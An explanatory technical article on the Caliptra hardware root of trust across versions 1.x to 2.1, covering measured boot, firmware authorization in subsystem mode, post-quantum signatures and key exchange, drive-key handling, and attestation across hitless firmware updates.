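Project speakers at Hot Chips (2023) described the owner's authorization as "stateless", presumably because the chip doesn't have to store the owner's key between boots. This makes resale easier, since the next owner can sign with a different key. Burned fuses give stronger protection but tie the chip to one owner's key, unless the chipmaker has provided a way to replace it.

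### Old firmware with a valid signature

An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so each image also has a *security version number*. The ROM rejects an image if its number is lower than the counter in the fuses.

The security version number is separate from the ordinary release number. Suppose release 10 has security number 2 and a serious flaw, and release 11 fixes the flaw and has security number 3. While the counter is at 2, the chip will start either release, so the owner can go back to release 10 if release 11 causes trouble. Once the owner is satisfied and has the counter raised to 3, the chip will never start release 10 again. Caliptra 1.x can't burn the fuses itself, so even after the fixed release is installed, the chip will still start the old one until the SoC raises the counter.

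CHIPS Alliance expects chipmakers to raise the numbers sparingly and requires each counter to reach at least 64. But its fuse map gives the FMC's counter only 32 bits, while the runtime firmware's counter has 128. If each increase burns one bit, as is common for counters in fuses, the FMC's counter could only reach 32.

Another fuse turns off rollback protection. CHIPS Alliance provides it for servers where a separate root of trust on the motherboard manages firmware versions. A verifier can detect that protection is off because the ROM includes the setting in PCR0.

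### The 32 registers and the first signed report

By the time the runtime firmware starts, Caliptra's boot code has filled the first four registers. CHIPS Alliance allocates all 32 as follows:

| Register | Content | Extended by | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Settings, hashes of the chipmaker's and owner's keys, hash of the FMC | ROM | Current |
| PCR1 | The same | ROM | Cumulative |
| PCR2 | Hashes of the runtime firmware and the manifest | FMC | Current |
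| PCR3 | The same | FMC | Cumulative |
| PCR4 to PCR30 | Anything the rest of the chip asks Caliptra to record | Runtime firmware | Depends on use |
| PCR31 | Measurements from the stash command | ROM, then runtime firmware | Cumulative |

A current register describes only the firmware running now, while a cumulative one also includes earlier versions since the last cold boot. The two kinds differ only after the firmware is updated without a restart, so right after a cold boot PCR0 and PCR1 hold the same value, as do PCR2 and PCR3.

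The settings in PCR0 are nine one-byte values, including the lifecycle state, the debug lock, which of the chipmaker's keys signed the firmware, and whether the fuses contain an owner hash. From the owner-hash setting, a verifier can tell whether Caliptra enforced the owner's key or only reported it.

Caliptra logs the values that its boot code adds to the registers. It doesn't log the values that other firmware adds to PCR4 through PCR30 through requests to Caliptra. A chipmaker that uses those registers has to keep its own log so that a verifier can interpret them.

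To obtain the first signed report, the chipmaker's firmware sends Caliptra a command containing the remote party's 32-byte random number, or *nonce*. Caliptra's hardware computes

digest = Hash(PCR0 || PCR1 || ... || PCR31 || nonce)

and signs the digest, which takes about 2.3 milliseconds. The reply contains all 32 register values, the nonce, the digest and the signature. The verifier computes the digest again from the values, checks the signature and the certificates behind it, and replays the logs.

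The signing circuit always uses slot 7 of the key vault, where the ROM has put the FMC's alias key. An attacker who takes over the runtime firmware after startup can withhold the report or extend registers further, but shouldn't be able to get the hardware to sign made-up register values.

### Keys and signatures for the rest of the chip

A signed copy of the registers is enough to report what the chip has started, but other firmware in the chip may need to sign its own messages. For this, Caliptra offers the *DICE Protection Environment* (DPE), an interface from the Trusted Computing Group that lets other parts of the chip use keys that stay inside Caliptra.

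The DPE organizes measurements as a tree. Each entry, called a *context*, contains the measurement of one component and a label for its type. Before boot code loads a new component, it can have Caliptra add a context for that component below the boot code's own. Caliptra returns a *handle* that identifies the new context in later requests.

When a component requests a signature, Caliptra derives a secret for its context:

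context secret = KDF(runtime secret, label, measurements from this context up to the root)

KDF stands for *key derivation function*, here one based on HMAC. The caller chooses the label. Caliptra derives a key pair from the secret, signs the data, and erases both the secret and the private key. It derives them again for the next request. In response to another command, it issues a certificate for the public key. The certificate lists the measurements and is signed with the runtime alias key.

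As with the alias keys, different code gets a different key. If boot code B loads firmware F, F's key depends on the hashes of B and F and on Caliptra's own firmware. If B correctly measures a replacement, F′, then F′ can't get F's key, because Caliptra takes the measurements from its own records.

A common use is to answer requests under the *Security Protocol and Data Model* (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF that lets one component in a server request another's certificates and signed measurements. For example, the server's management controller might send such a request to the GPU. In passive mode, the program that answers runs on one of the SoC's application processors, according to CHIPS Alliance's 2.1 specification. It gets the certificates from Caliptra and sends them to the management controller. When the controller requests signed measurements, the program, which never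 has the private key, prepares the reply, has Caliptra sign it and sends it back.

Caliptra identifies each caller by a number that the chip's internal bus attaches to its requests. The signed firmware header specifies which caller has high privilege, and only that caller can obtain finished certificates from the DPE. Other callers can get a certificate request, which they must submit to another authority.

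Each privilege level has its own limit of 16 active contexts, so a low-privilege component can't use up all the space. The runtime firmware creates the first contexts, which count against the high-privilege limit. One records the history of Caliptra's own firmware, one records which callers may use the mailbox, and up to eight come from the ROM's stash. If the boot code has used the whole stash, only six contexts remain for the high-privilege caller.

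Boot code can also keep using the stash command after the runtime firmware has started. Caliptra then adds the measurement to both the DPE and PCR31. CHIPS Alliance intends this for code that rarely changes and would be hard to keep compatible with new versions of the DPE interface.

### Firmware that Caliptra records but doesn't stop

At startup, Caliptra 1.x checks the signature and version of only its own firmware. For the rest of the chip, CHIPS Alliance requires only measurement. If the chipmaker's boot code sends Caliptra the hash of a malicious program, Caliptra records it like any other hash, and the boot code can then run the program.

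Caliptra could not easily do more because, as the speakers at Hot Chips explained, it can only respond to requests on the chip's internal bus and can't start any. It therefore can't read another controller's firmware to check a reported hash, or keep that controller from running it. The speakers compared Caliptra to a door that records who enters a room, which is a little generous because Caliptra depends on the chipmaker's code to report each piece of firmware.

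The chipmaker can still block bad firmware by other means. Its boot code can use Caliptra to check an ECDSA or LMS signature on any piece of firmware, but Caliptra only returns the result, and the boot code determines what happens next. A chip may also have a separate secure-boot system. In both cases the protection comes from the chipmaker's code, which outsiders may not be able to inspect.

CHIPS Alliance left updates and recovery out of Caliptra 1.x partly to keep the block small. It also argues that leaving them out doesn't weaken security, because an attacker with physical access can easily defeat any recovery mechanism, wherever it is. That argument is reasonable for physical attacks, but recovery would help against an attacker who corrupts firmware over the network and can't tamper with the board. Operators of 1.x chips have to get recovery from another part, such as a separate root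 of trust on the motherboard.

Suppose the GPU in the example loads power-management firmware with a known vulnerability. The boot code hashes the firmware, reports the hash to Caliptra and then runs the firmware. When the cloud company's verification service requests a report, it finds the hash on its list of vulnerable versions and does not let customers use the server. The firmware has been running since the GPU started, and it keeps running until someone updates the GPU or turns it off.

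## Starting a chip with Caliptra 2.x, and what changed from 1.0

Version 2.0 added a way to stop firmware like this before it runs. In *subsystem mode*, Caliptra works with several other open-source blocks. It checks the firmware for the rest of the chip against a signed list and gives the start signal only for images on that list. Chipmakers can still choose passive mode in 2.x.

In 1.x, Caliptra could only respond to requests on the chip's internal bus. Version 2.0 added a *DMA engine*, a circuit that copies data between memories without occupying the processor. Caliptra can now fetch an image itself, write it to the memory it will run from, and hash it there.

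### The parts of the subsystem

The specifications now call the original block *Caliptra Core*. In subsystem mode, the main component alongside it is the *Manufacturer Control Unit* (MCU), a second RISC-V processor that runs the chipmaker's platform firmware. Every chip in this mode uses the same open-source processor design, and the chipmaker writes or adapts the firmware. In passive mode, each chipmaker uses its own controller instead.

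| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Caliptra Core | Keeps the identity keys and measurements, checks firmware, and does the cryptography |
| MCU | Sets up the chip, controls resets, and fetches most of the firmware |
| Manufacturer Control Interface (MCI) | Holds the start signals, resets the MCU, and moves secret fuse values to Caliptra |
| Fuse controller | Reads and burns the fuses, and separates the secret ones from those that software may use |
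| Life-cycle controller | Takes the chip through its test, manufacturing, production and scrap states |
| I3C interface with streaming boot | Receives firmware from outside the chip |

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) forbids cryptographic functions in the MCU and keeps it outside the part of the chip that falls under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. This presumably lets a chipmaker change the MCU's firmware without having the cryptography certified again. The MCU has to go through Caliptra for hashes, signature checks and keys.

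Caliptra 2.0 has more commands for such requests, covering encryption, key exchange and random numbers as well as signatures. The MCU refers to each key by a handle, and Caliptra keeps the key encrypted in its own data memory. CHIPS Alliance intends these commands mainly for protocols such as SPDM, not for heavy traffic. In subsystem mode, the program that answers SPDM requests runs on the MCU.

The project also publishes reference code for the MCU. The ROM is written in Rust, and the firmware uses Tock, an open-source operating-system kernel that isolates applications from the code that controls the hardware. Chipmakers can build on this code, so chips with identical subsystems may run quite different MCU firmware.

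The new parts also change how Caliptra gets its secrets. In 1.x, the chipmaker's boot code could carry the scrambled UDS seed from the fuses to Caliptra. In subsystem mode, dedicated circuits carry it, and CHIPS Alliance requires that no ROM or firmware in a production chip be able to read the secret fuses. The chipmaker still supplies the internal bus that connects all these parts.

### A cold boot in subsystem mode

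Suppose the GPU in the server contains Caliptra 2.1 in subsystem mode and has no storage for its own firmware. The firmware is on the server's *management controller*, a small separate computer on the board that operators use to monitor and restart the machine. The controller connects to the GPU over I3C, a two-wire bus for short messages between chips.

The main specification and CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*, which describes the MCU's boot code, give this sequence:

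1. The MCU starts from its ROM, prepares the I3C interface and releases Caliptra from reset.
2. The hardware gives Caliptra the secret fuse values. The MCU's ROM copies the other values, including the hash of the chipmaker's keys and the version counters, and locks the settings.
3. Caliptra's ROM tests its cryptographic functions and derives the identity keys, as in 1.x.
4. The MCU's ROM sends Caliptra the command to load firmware. Caliptra's ROM sets a status register to show that it is waiting for image 0.
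5. The management controller sends image 0, which is Caliptra's own firmware. Caliptra's ROM checks it, measures it and starts it.
6. Caliptra's runtime firmware requests image 1, the *SoC manifest*. This is the signed list of firmware that the chip may run. Caliptra checks the signature and records a measurement of the manifest.
7. Caliptra requests image 2, the MCU's firmware. It writes the image to the MCU's memory, hashes it there and compares the hash with the manifest.
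8. If the hashes match, Caliptra sets the *go* bit. The MCU's ROM, which has been polling for this bit, resets the MCU's processor, and after the reset it jumps to the new firmware.
9. The MCU's firmware fetches the remaining images and has Caliptra authorize each one.

The management controller sends the first three images in blocks of 256 bytes. When a block is complete, a signal inside the chip triggers Caliptra's DMA engine to collect it. If the management controller sends data faster than the engine collects it, the I3C interface rejects the transfer. Caliptra starts checking the image only after the management controller has sent the last block and written an activation command. CHIPS Alliance calls this procedure *streaming boot*.

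In step 2, after the MCU's ROM locks the settings, it reads several of them back and compares them with the values it meant to write. These include the hashes of the keys that can open the chip for debugging. Another component on the bus could overwrite those hashes before the lock takes effect, so the ROM stops with a fatal error if it finds a difference.

Caliptra relies on the MCU's ROM to supply the hash of the chipmaker's public keys. If the ROM supplied a different hash, Caliptra would accept firmware signed with the matching private keys. The ROM cannot change after manufacture, so substituting the hash is hard without a flaw in the ROM or a well-timed disturbance of the chip's power. A verifier could also detect the substitution, because Caliptra includes the hash in PCR0.

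The MCU may have to apply settings before Caliptra's firmware has loaded, for example to start the chip's clocks. As in 1.x, it must report the security-sensitive settings to Caliptra, and early measurements are limited to eight. The reference ROM for 2.1 avoids this limit in subsystem mode by sending its measurements, including a hash of itself, after Caliptra's runtime firmware has started.

### The SoC manifest and the go signal

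The manifest contains a hash for each image and information such as the address to which Caliptra should copy the MCU's firmware. Caliptra uses the fuses to authenticate the chipmaker's keys, those keys to authenticate its own firmware package, keys from that package to check the manifest's signature, and the manifest to authenticate everything else. However many controllers the chip has, Caliptra needs to check signatures only on its own package and the manifest, and it can compare hashes for the rest.

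Version 1.2 had introduced such a manifest for 1.x chips, but the chipmaker's code had to send Caliptra the request and act on the result. In subsystem mode, the hardware enforces the result for the MCU's firmware. Until Caliptra sets the go bit, only Caliptra can read or write the part of the MCU's memory that holds the firmware. Caliptra hashes the image in that memory, so neither the MCU nor any other component on the bus can swap the image between the check and the start.

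The manifest also has its own security version number, and the chip has a fuse counter that sets the lowest number it will accept. Suppose the chipmaker fixes the flaw in the GPU's power-management firmware and issues a new manifest that lists only the fixed version and has a higher security version number. Until the operator has the counter raised, someone who controls the management controller can still send the old manifest with the old firmware, and Caliptra will authorize both. After that, Caliptra rejects the old manifest, and no manifest it accepts lists the vulnerable firmware.

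Caliptra 2.x also simplifies the version check for its own firmware. A single 128-bit counter covers both the FMC and the runtime firmware, so the FMC no longer has a separate 32-bit counter.

Version 2.1 adds encrypted MCU firmware, in subsystem mode only. Caliptra first compares the encrypted image with the manifest. The MCU's ROM then derives or imports a key inside Caliptra and has Caliptra decrypt the image in the MCU's memory. A second command activates the decrypted image. Encryption keeps the chipmaker's code secret from anyone who copies it from the management controller or listens on the I3C bus. The signature and hash checks already prevent tampering.

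### The rest of the chip's firmware

After step 8, the MCU has a full communications program and no longer needs the simple block transfer. It fetches the remaining images with *PLDM for Firmware Update*, a DMTF standard for delivering firmware to a server's components. It may also read some data from storage attached to the chip. For each image, the MCU has Caliptra compute a hash, then sends Caliptra the image's identifier. Caliptra looks up the identifier in the manifest, compares the hash listed there with the computed one and, if they match, sets a go bit for that image.

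The guarantee is weaker for other controllers' firmware than for the MCU's own. CHIPS Alliance requires that no image run before Caliptra has authorized it, but the other controllers' memories are outside the subsystem, and each chipmaker designs them differently. The go bit also drives a wire, which a chipmaker can connect to a circuit that keeps a controller stopped until the wire's signal changes. Or the MCU's firmware can read Caliptra's reply and start the controller itself, but then an attacker who takes over that firmware could start the controller even if Caliptra has refused to authorize its image.

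Copying the image is another weak point. The MCU can send an image to Caliptra for hashing and write it to the destination controller in the same pass. Caliptra then authorizes the bytes it received and relies on the MCU to have written the same bytes to that controller. A chipmaker can reduce this risk by placing the image in a separate memory that Caliptra reads directly. CHIPS Alliance describes later updates as working this way.

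Subsystem mode therefore moves much of the trust from many pieces of chipmaker code to the MCU's firmware. This still improves on 1.x, because Caliptra checks that firmware before it runs and a verifier can see its measurement.

Large processors often consist of several pieces of silicon, called *chiplets*, in one package. If more than one chiplet has its own security controller, the main chiplet starts first, as just described. Its MCU then fetches the other chiplets' firmware and streams it to them over the links inside the package, much as the management controller did for the main chiplet. CHIPS Alliance also allows one security controller to serve all the chiplets.

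### Recovery, updates and a change of owner

NIST, the US standards institute, divides firmware protection into three tasks: preventing unauthorized changes, detecting corruption, and recovering from it. The Open Compute Project (2025) limits Caliptra Core to detecting corruption in its own firmware and measuring the rest of the chip. Updates and recovery must come from the subsystem or, in passive mode, from another root of trust on the board.

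In subsystem mode, recovery uses the same interface as an ordinary start. If Caliptra's ROM rejects image 0, it sets the status registers to "recovery failed" and "fatal error". The management controller can read these registers, reset the chip and send a good copy. The GPU in the example has no stored firmware for an attacker to corrupt, so a clean copy on the management controller is enough to restore it. Many systems use their recovery path only in an emergency, but here every start uses it, so an operator would quickly notice if it stopped working.

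The disadvantage is that the GPU can't start without the management controller. An attacker who takes over that controller can keep the GPU out of service, or choose the oldest release that the version counters still allow. They can't use it to start firmware without a valid signature or a matching hash.

Chips with their own storage can also use streaming boot. The MCU reads the images and writes them into the receiving interface over the chip's internal bus, with I3C communication switched off. Caliptra receives the data in the same form either way, so these chips don't need a separate version of its ROM.

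Caliptra checks update images against the manifest in the same way, even while the chip is running. The MCU's firmware can also burn the fuses that must change after the chip leaves the factory, such as version counters and records of revoked keys. In 1.x, each chipmaker had to provide its own way to burn these fuses.

Version 2.0 also makes it easier to give a chip a new owner. The MCU's ROM normally passes Caliptra the owner's key hash from the fuses, but it can substitute another hash before Caliptra's firmware loads. To support this, Caliptra's ROM can check signatures for the MCU and derive a key that stays the same across firmware versions. The MCU can presumably use that key to protect a stored record of the current owner. A second-hand buyer could then have the chip enforce their own key even though the first owner had burned one into the fuses.

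Subsystem mode also has a standard procedure for opening a chip for debugging. The ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance defines up to eight levels of access, each with its own authorized keys. When an engineer requests a level, Caliptra sends back the chip's identifier and a 48-byte random number. The engineer must return both with two signatures, one using ECDSA and the other using a newer scheme that should resist quantum computers. A recording of the engineer's response can't be used to unlock another chip or to unlock the same chip later.

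### Passive mode in a 2.x chip

A 2.x chip does not necessarily have any of these protections, because in passive mode it starts like a 1.x chip. CHIPS Alliance lists both modes as supported for 2.0 and 2.1.

A chipmaker may have good reason to stay with passive mode if it already has a security controller that it has tested over several generations. Replacing that controller with the MCU would mean rewriting much of the platform's firmware. Passive mode lets the chipmaker keep the controller and still get the newer cryptography in Caliptra Core.

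A buyer therefore can't tell from "contains Caliptra 2.1" whether Caliptra can block the chip's other firmware. That depends on which mode the chip uses and, in subsystem mode, on whether the go signals stop the other controllers in hardware or only through the MCU's firmware.

### Signatures that should resist quantum computers

Unlike authorization, the new signatures are available in both modes. ECDSA, the main signature scheme in 1.x, is secure only as long as nobody can compute a private key from the public one. Ordinary computers cannot feasibly do this, but a sufficiently large quantum computer could, using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. Someone with such a machine could compute the chipmaker's private key and sign firmware for all its chips, or compute a single chip's identity key and impersonate that chip.

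Caliptra 1.x addressed only the first of these attacks, through the optional LMS signature on its firmware. LMS relies only on a hash function, which quantum computers weaken much less. But an LMS key is a large set of keys that are each safe to use only once, and the signer must keep a permanent record of which ones it has used. A company that signs a few firmware releases a year can do this, but it would be much harder for a chip that signs reports on request and derives its keys again at every start. Caliptra 1.x uses only ECDSA for certificates and reports.

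Version 2.0 added *ML-DSA*, a signature scheme that NIST standardized in 2024. It is based on problems that no known quantum algorithm can solve efficiently. These problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The signer doesn't have to track used keys, so a chip can sign as often as necessary. Caliptra uses ML-DSA-87, the strongest of the three standard versions. CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's list of algorithms for national-security systems, calls for this version.

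The cost is mainly in size. The firmware format from CHIPS Alliance gives these figures:

| Scheme | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes |
| LMS, with Caliptra's settings | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |

An ML-DSA-87 signature is about 48 times as long as an ECDSA signature, and the public key is 27 times as long. A firmware package needs a public key and a signature from each of the chipmaker and the owner. Together these take up 14,438 bytes with ML-DSA-87, compared with 384 for ECDSA.

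In 1.x, the package contained all the chipmaker's public keys in full. To save space, CHIPS Alliance changed the 2.x package to contain a list of 48-byte hashes, one for each key, and the full text of only the keys in use. Four ML-DSA-87 keys would take up 10,368 bytes, while their hashes take up 192. The ROM first compares a hash of the list with the fuses, then checks that the key in use matches its entry in the list.

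The keys, hashes and signatures at the front of the package now take up more than 16 KiB, so they don't fit in the 2.1 mailbox, which holds exactly 16 KiB in subsystem mode. The CHIPS Alliance hardware specification lists an external staging area among the changes in 2.1, probably for this reason.

Each 2.x package has an ECDSA signature and a second signature, either LMS or ML-DSA-87. A fuse setting determines which second signature the chip expects. The ROM requires both signatures to be valid, so an attacker has to break two unrelated schemes. This also protects against an undiscovered weakness in ML-DSA, which is much newer than ECDSA.

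### Two chains of certificates

For the chip's identity, Caliptra 2.x derives an ML-DSA-87 key pair alongside each ECDSA pair. According to the ROM specification, Caliptra issues two certificates at each stage, one signed with ECDSA and one with ML-DSA-87, and has separate commands for retrieving them. The main specification instead describes certificates with two signatures each, but the ROM specification is more likely to be right because it is closer to the code. Caliptra can also sign its PCR reports with ML-DSA-87.

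The ML-DSA-87 certificate chain protects against quantum attacks only if the verifier requires it. If the verifier still accepts the ECDSA chain alone, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge that chain and omit the ML-DSA-87 one. Operators with older verification software will have to update it to get this protection.

The longer keys and signatures also make the certificates harder to store and send. In a chain of four certificates, from the IDevID to the runtime firmware, ML-DSA-87 keys and signatures take up nearly 29 KB, compared with 768 bytes for ECDSA. For 1.x, CHIPS Alliance recommended storing the IDevID certificate's signature in fuses. An ML-DSA-87 signature would need about 37,000 fuse bits, so chipmakers will probably prefer to store it elsewhere.

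An ML-DSA-87 private key is nearly 5 KB long, but a slot in Caliptra's key vault holds only 64 bytes. Caliptra therefore stores a 32-byte seed instead, and the hardware recomputes the private key from it for each signature.

### Adams Bridge and key exchange

*Adams Bridge*, an open-source circuit that accelerates lattice-based cryptography, does this. It performs the complete operation in hardware, including the most demanding steps: hashing, generating random-looking values and multiplying long polynomials. It also has countermeasures against *side-channel attacks*, in which someone works out a key from small variations in a chip's power use or electromagnetic signals. These countermeasures matter for Caliptra because an attacker may have physical access to the chip.

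The accelerator in Caliptra 2.0 supports ML-DSA. Adams Bridge 2.0, in Caliptra 2.1, adds *ML-KEM*, a related standard for key exchange. One side sends a public key, which the other uses to produce a shared secret and an encrypted message. The first side uses its private key to recover the same secret from the message, and both sides can then use the secret to encrypt their communication. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge ML-KEM Hardware Specification*, the circuit supports only ML-KEM-1024, the largest version, because CNSA 2.0 doesn't permit the smaller ones.

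Key exchange is in one respect more urgent than signatures, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when a quantum computer becomes available, but can't forge signatures until then. However, a server chip may stay in service for many years, and nobody can add a new signature scheme to its ROM later. Chipmakers therefore have to adopt quantum-resistant algorithms for both well before anyone builds such a computer.

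New mathematical attacks, as well as quantum computers, could threaten older algorithms. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms, so it does not show that P-384 is affected. Such weaknesses matter for chips because nobody can replace an algorithm in a chip's circuits or ROM after manufacture.

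Caliptra 2.0 introduced the subsystem and ML-DSA, and 2.1 added ML-KEM, according to the CHIPS Alliance release list and the hardware specification. A chip with 2.0 hardware can't gain the ML-KEM circuit through a firmware update. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, compares 2.1 with 1.0 and presents all three features as advances, which can give the impression that they all arrived in 2.1. LMS support also developed in stages, with 1.0 checking signatures in software and 1.1 adding a circuit to speed this up.

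Cryptography now takes up most of the design. Bryankel puts the complete 2.1 subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, the basic elements of a digital circuit. About 62% of these, or roughly a million, are in the cryptographic accelerators, the key vault and the circuits that move keys.

### Keys for encrypted drives

Version 2.1 also includes *OCP L.O.C.K.* (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key-management), which Microsoft developed with Google and the storage companies Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. It is for self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything they store with a *media encryption key*. Destroying every copy of that key makes the data unreadable, so an owner can erase a drive without overwriting it.

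With L.O.C.K., Caliptra's hardware decrypts the media key into the key vault, and the DMA engine sends it from there to the drive's encryption circuit. Firmware starts these steps but can't read the decrypted key. The hardware fixes the key's destination at startup, and firmware can't change it until the next cold boot.

Malicious firmware could still misuse the media key. During loading, Caliptra's firmware briefly has a copy of the key with one layer of encryption left. CHIPS Alliance warns that firmware with this copy could have the hardware unlock the drive without the user's access key, so it requires the firmware to erase the copy immediately after use. Compromised firmware can also choose a new media key, which puts data written from then on at risk but doesn't expose data written under an earlier key. The drive's maker is responsible for protecting the key once it reaches the drive's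 encryption circuit.

### The three versions compared

The table leaves out versions 1.1 and 1.2, which kept the passive arrangement. "Subsystem" marks functions that a 2.x chip has only in subsystem mode.

| | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes | Passive | Passive or subsystem | Passive or subsystem |
| Firmware for the rest of the chip | Caliptra records measurements | Subsystem: Caliptra authorizes images before they run | As in 2.0, with support for encrypted MCU firmware |
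| Recovery of corrupted firmware | Another part of the server | Subsystem: streaming boot | Subsystem: streaming boot |
| Source of the UDS seed | Chipmaker's equipment | Subsystem: Caliptra can generate it | Subsystem: Caliptra can generate it |
| Signatures on Caliptra's firmware | ECDSA, optionally with LMS | ECDSA with LMS or ML-DSA-87 | ECDSA with LMS or ML-DSA-87 |
| Identity certificates | ECDSA | ECDSA and ML-DSA-87 | ECDSA and ML-DSA-87 |
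| Key exchange in hardware | None | ECDH, based on elliptic curves | ECDH and ML-KEM-1024 |
| Keys for encrypted drives | No | No | OCP L.O.C.K. |

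## Updating firmware without a restart, and proving which versions ran

A cloud server can run for months between cold boots, and its suppliers may fix several firmware flaws in that time. If a fix needs a restart, the operator has to interrupt customers' programs or move them to other machines. Operators therefore prefer a *hitless* update, which replaces firmware while the rest of the machine keeps running. Caliptra can update its own runtime firmware this way, and subsystem mode extends the method to the rest of the chip.

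Unlike a restart, a hitless update doesn't clear the chip's working memory. The new firmware inherits data from the old firmware, and other parts of the chip stay in whatever state the old firmware left them. The firmware versions that ran earlier therefore matter as well as the current one.

CHIPS Alliance illustrates this with three versions of a chip's firmware. One chip boots version A, and its operator updates it to B and then to C. Another chip of the same model goes straight from A to C. If the chips report only the version they booted and the version they are running, both report A and C. Suppose someone then discovers that attackers could take over version B. The operator can't tell which chips ran B, so it has to restart all of them or accept that some may be compromised.

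### How Caliptra replaces its own firmware

According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* and the ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance, an update goes roughly as follows:

1. The chipmaker's firmware puts a complete new package into the mailbox, using the same command as at a cold boot in passive mode.
2. Caliptra's runtime firmware locks the mailbox against further writing and triggers an update reset.
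3. The hardware resets only Caliptra's processor core and unlocks its instruction memory, as the hardware specification from CHIPS Alliance describes. The rest of the chip keeps running.
4. The ROM checks the package's signatures, hashes and security version number. It also compares parts of the package with values that it saved at the last cold boot.
5. If the package passes, the ROM copies the new runtime firmware into instruction memory and starts the FMC again.
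6. The FMC measures the new runtime firmware, derives a new runtime secret and alias key, issues a new certificate and starts the firmware.

If the package fails a check, the ROM restarts the old firmware and reports a non-fatal error. The same failure is fatal at a cold boot, when Caliptra has no earlier firmware in memory. The runtime firmware also has a command that checks a package without installing it, so an operator can find a faulty package before the update.

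The update changes only the copy in Caliptra's memory. The operator also has to replace the copy in storage, or the chip will load the old version at its next cold boot.

### Why the FMC has to wait for a restart

In step 4, the ROM rejects any package whose FMC differs from the one it started at the last cold boot. A new FMC would need a new alias key and a certificate signed with the LDevID key, but the ROM erased the LDevID private key during startup. To update the FMC on a running machine, Caliptra would have to keep the IDevID and LDevID private keys available after startup. CHIPS Alliance considers that a vulnerability and rules it out.

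The ROM also requires the same owner key and chipmaker signing keys as at the cold boot, because the FMC's certificate covers them too and Caliptra can't issue a corrected certificate without the LDevID key. If someone steals one of the chipmaker's signing keys, the chipmaker can sign its next release with another key, but a chip that cold-booted firmware signed with the stolen key will accept that release only at a cold boot.

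### The cumulative register

Caliptra records the current measurement of its runtime firmware in register PCR2 and the cumulative measurement in register PCR3. At a successful update, it clears PCR2 before extending it, but extends PCR3 without clearing it. In the formulas, *a*, *b* and *c* are the hashes of the three versions. The formulas leave out the hash of the firmware manifest, which the FMC also adds each time.

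On the chip that went from A to B to C, PCR3 takes these values:

1. P1 = SHA-384(0 || *a*)
2. P2 = SHA-384(P1 || *b*)
3. P3 = SHA-384(P2 || *c*)

On the chip that went from A to C, it takes these:

1. P1 = SHA-384(0 || *a*)
2. Q2 = SHA-384(P1 || *c*)

PCR2 is SHA-384(0 || *c*) on both chips. But PCR3 is P3 on one and Q2 on the other, because the chips hashed *c* together with different earlier values.

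To interpret PCR3, a verifier replays the unprotected log. For the first chip, the log lists *a*, *b* and *c*, and the replay gives P3. If an attacker deletes *b*, the replay gives Q2, which doesn't match the register. An attacker who destroys the log can make the chip fail attestation but can't make it pass with a false history.

An update reset erases Caliptra's internal log, so CHIPS Alliance advises callers to save it before each update. Without a saved copy, a verifier could still try plausible sequences of released versions until one produced the value in PCR3. This would be practical for a chip with a short history, but it is a poor substitute for keeping the log.

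PCR3 resets to zero at every cold boot, so it can't show whether the chip ran version B before the most recent one. An operator who wants a longer history has to keep the earlier signed reports.

### What the verifier checks

Suppose a verifier wants to confirm that a chip has not run version B since its last cold boot. It sends a nonce, and software on the server passes this to Caliptra's DPE, the interface through which other parts of the chip use Caliptra's keys. The verifier then examines six pieces of evidence, in the order that CHIPS Alliance gives:

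1. **An endorsement of the LDevID.** This can be the certificate chain from the chipmaker, a chain in which the owner has certified the IDevID, or the owner's own certificate for the LDevID. It shows that the key belongs to a chip the verifier has reason to trust.
2. **The FMC's certificate, signed with the LDevID key.** It contains the hash of the FMC as the ROM measured it. The verifier rejects the chip if the hash is not on its list of accepted versions.
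3. **The runtime firmware's certificate, signed with the FMC's alias key.** It identifies the version running now. If that is B, the verifier rejects the chip.
4. **A leaf certificate, signed with the runtime alias key.** This is the certificate for the key that will sign the nonce. It contains the value of PCR3 and the measurements of other components.
5. **The log.** The verifier replays it, compares the result with PCR3, and looks for *b* among the entries.
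6. **The nonce, signed with the leaf key.** This shows that the chip produced the signature after receiving the request and that the measurements in the leaf certificate are current.

The verifier has to check item 3 before relying on item 4 because the runtime firmware reads PCR3 and puts its value into the leaf certificate, and malicious firmware could put in a false value. Once item 3 shows that the chip is running A or C, both presumed good, the verifier can accept the PCR3 value as accurate.

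Caliptra also mixes PCR3 into every leaf key. Suppose an operator updates a chip from firmware A to B and then goes back to A. The runtime secret depends only on the FMC secret and the current firmware, so the chip gets back the runtime alias key it had before B. If the leaf key depended on nothing else, an attacker could present a leaf certificate from before the update, whose PCR3 value doesn't reflect B, and the chip could still sign the nonce with the matching key. Mixing in PCR3 changes the leaf key after B has run, so the chip can't sign with the old one.

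### What a malicious version B could falsify

While B is running, it controls the runtime alias key and can sign a leaf certificate with an invented value for PCR3. But the certificate for that alias key contains *b*, and B can't replace it because only the FMC could sign another one. B could also ignore the command to install C, but *b* would then stay in the runtime certificate until the operator restarted the chip.

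Once C is running, B can no longer sign anything, but data it changed may still be in Caliptra's memory. This memory holds the DPE's measurements of other components, and B could have altered them to hide malicious firmware elsewhere in the chip. B could not have removed its own hash from PCR3, because the hardware prevents firmware from clearing the register.

The memory that C inherits should contain only measurements, with no secrets or executable code, but C treats its contents as possibly malicious. According to CHIPS Alliance, the new firmware checks that the tree of measurements is well formed, that every entry leads back to the root, and that the root agrees with the PCRs. If a check fails, C disables attestation until the next cold boot. CHIPS Alliance concludes that B can't stop C from reporting PCR3 accurately. That conclusion depends on C's checks having no exploitable bugs, since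 C has to process data that B may have written.

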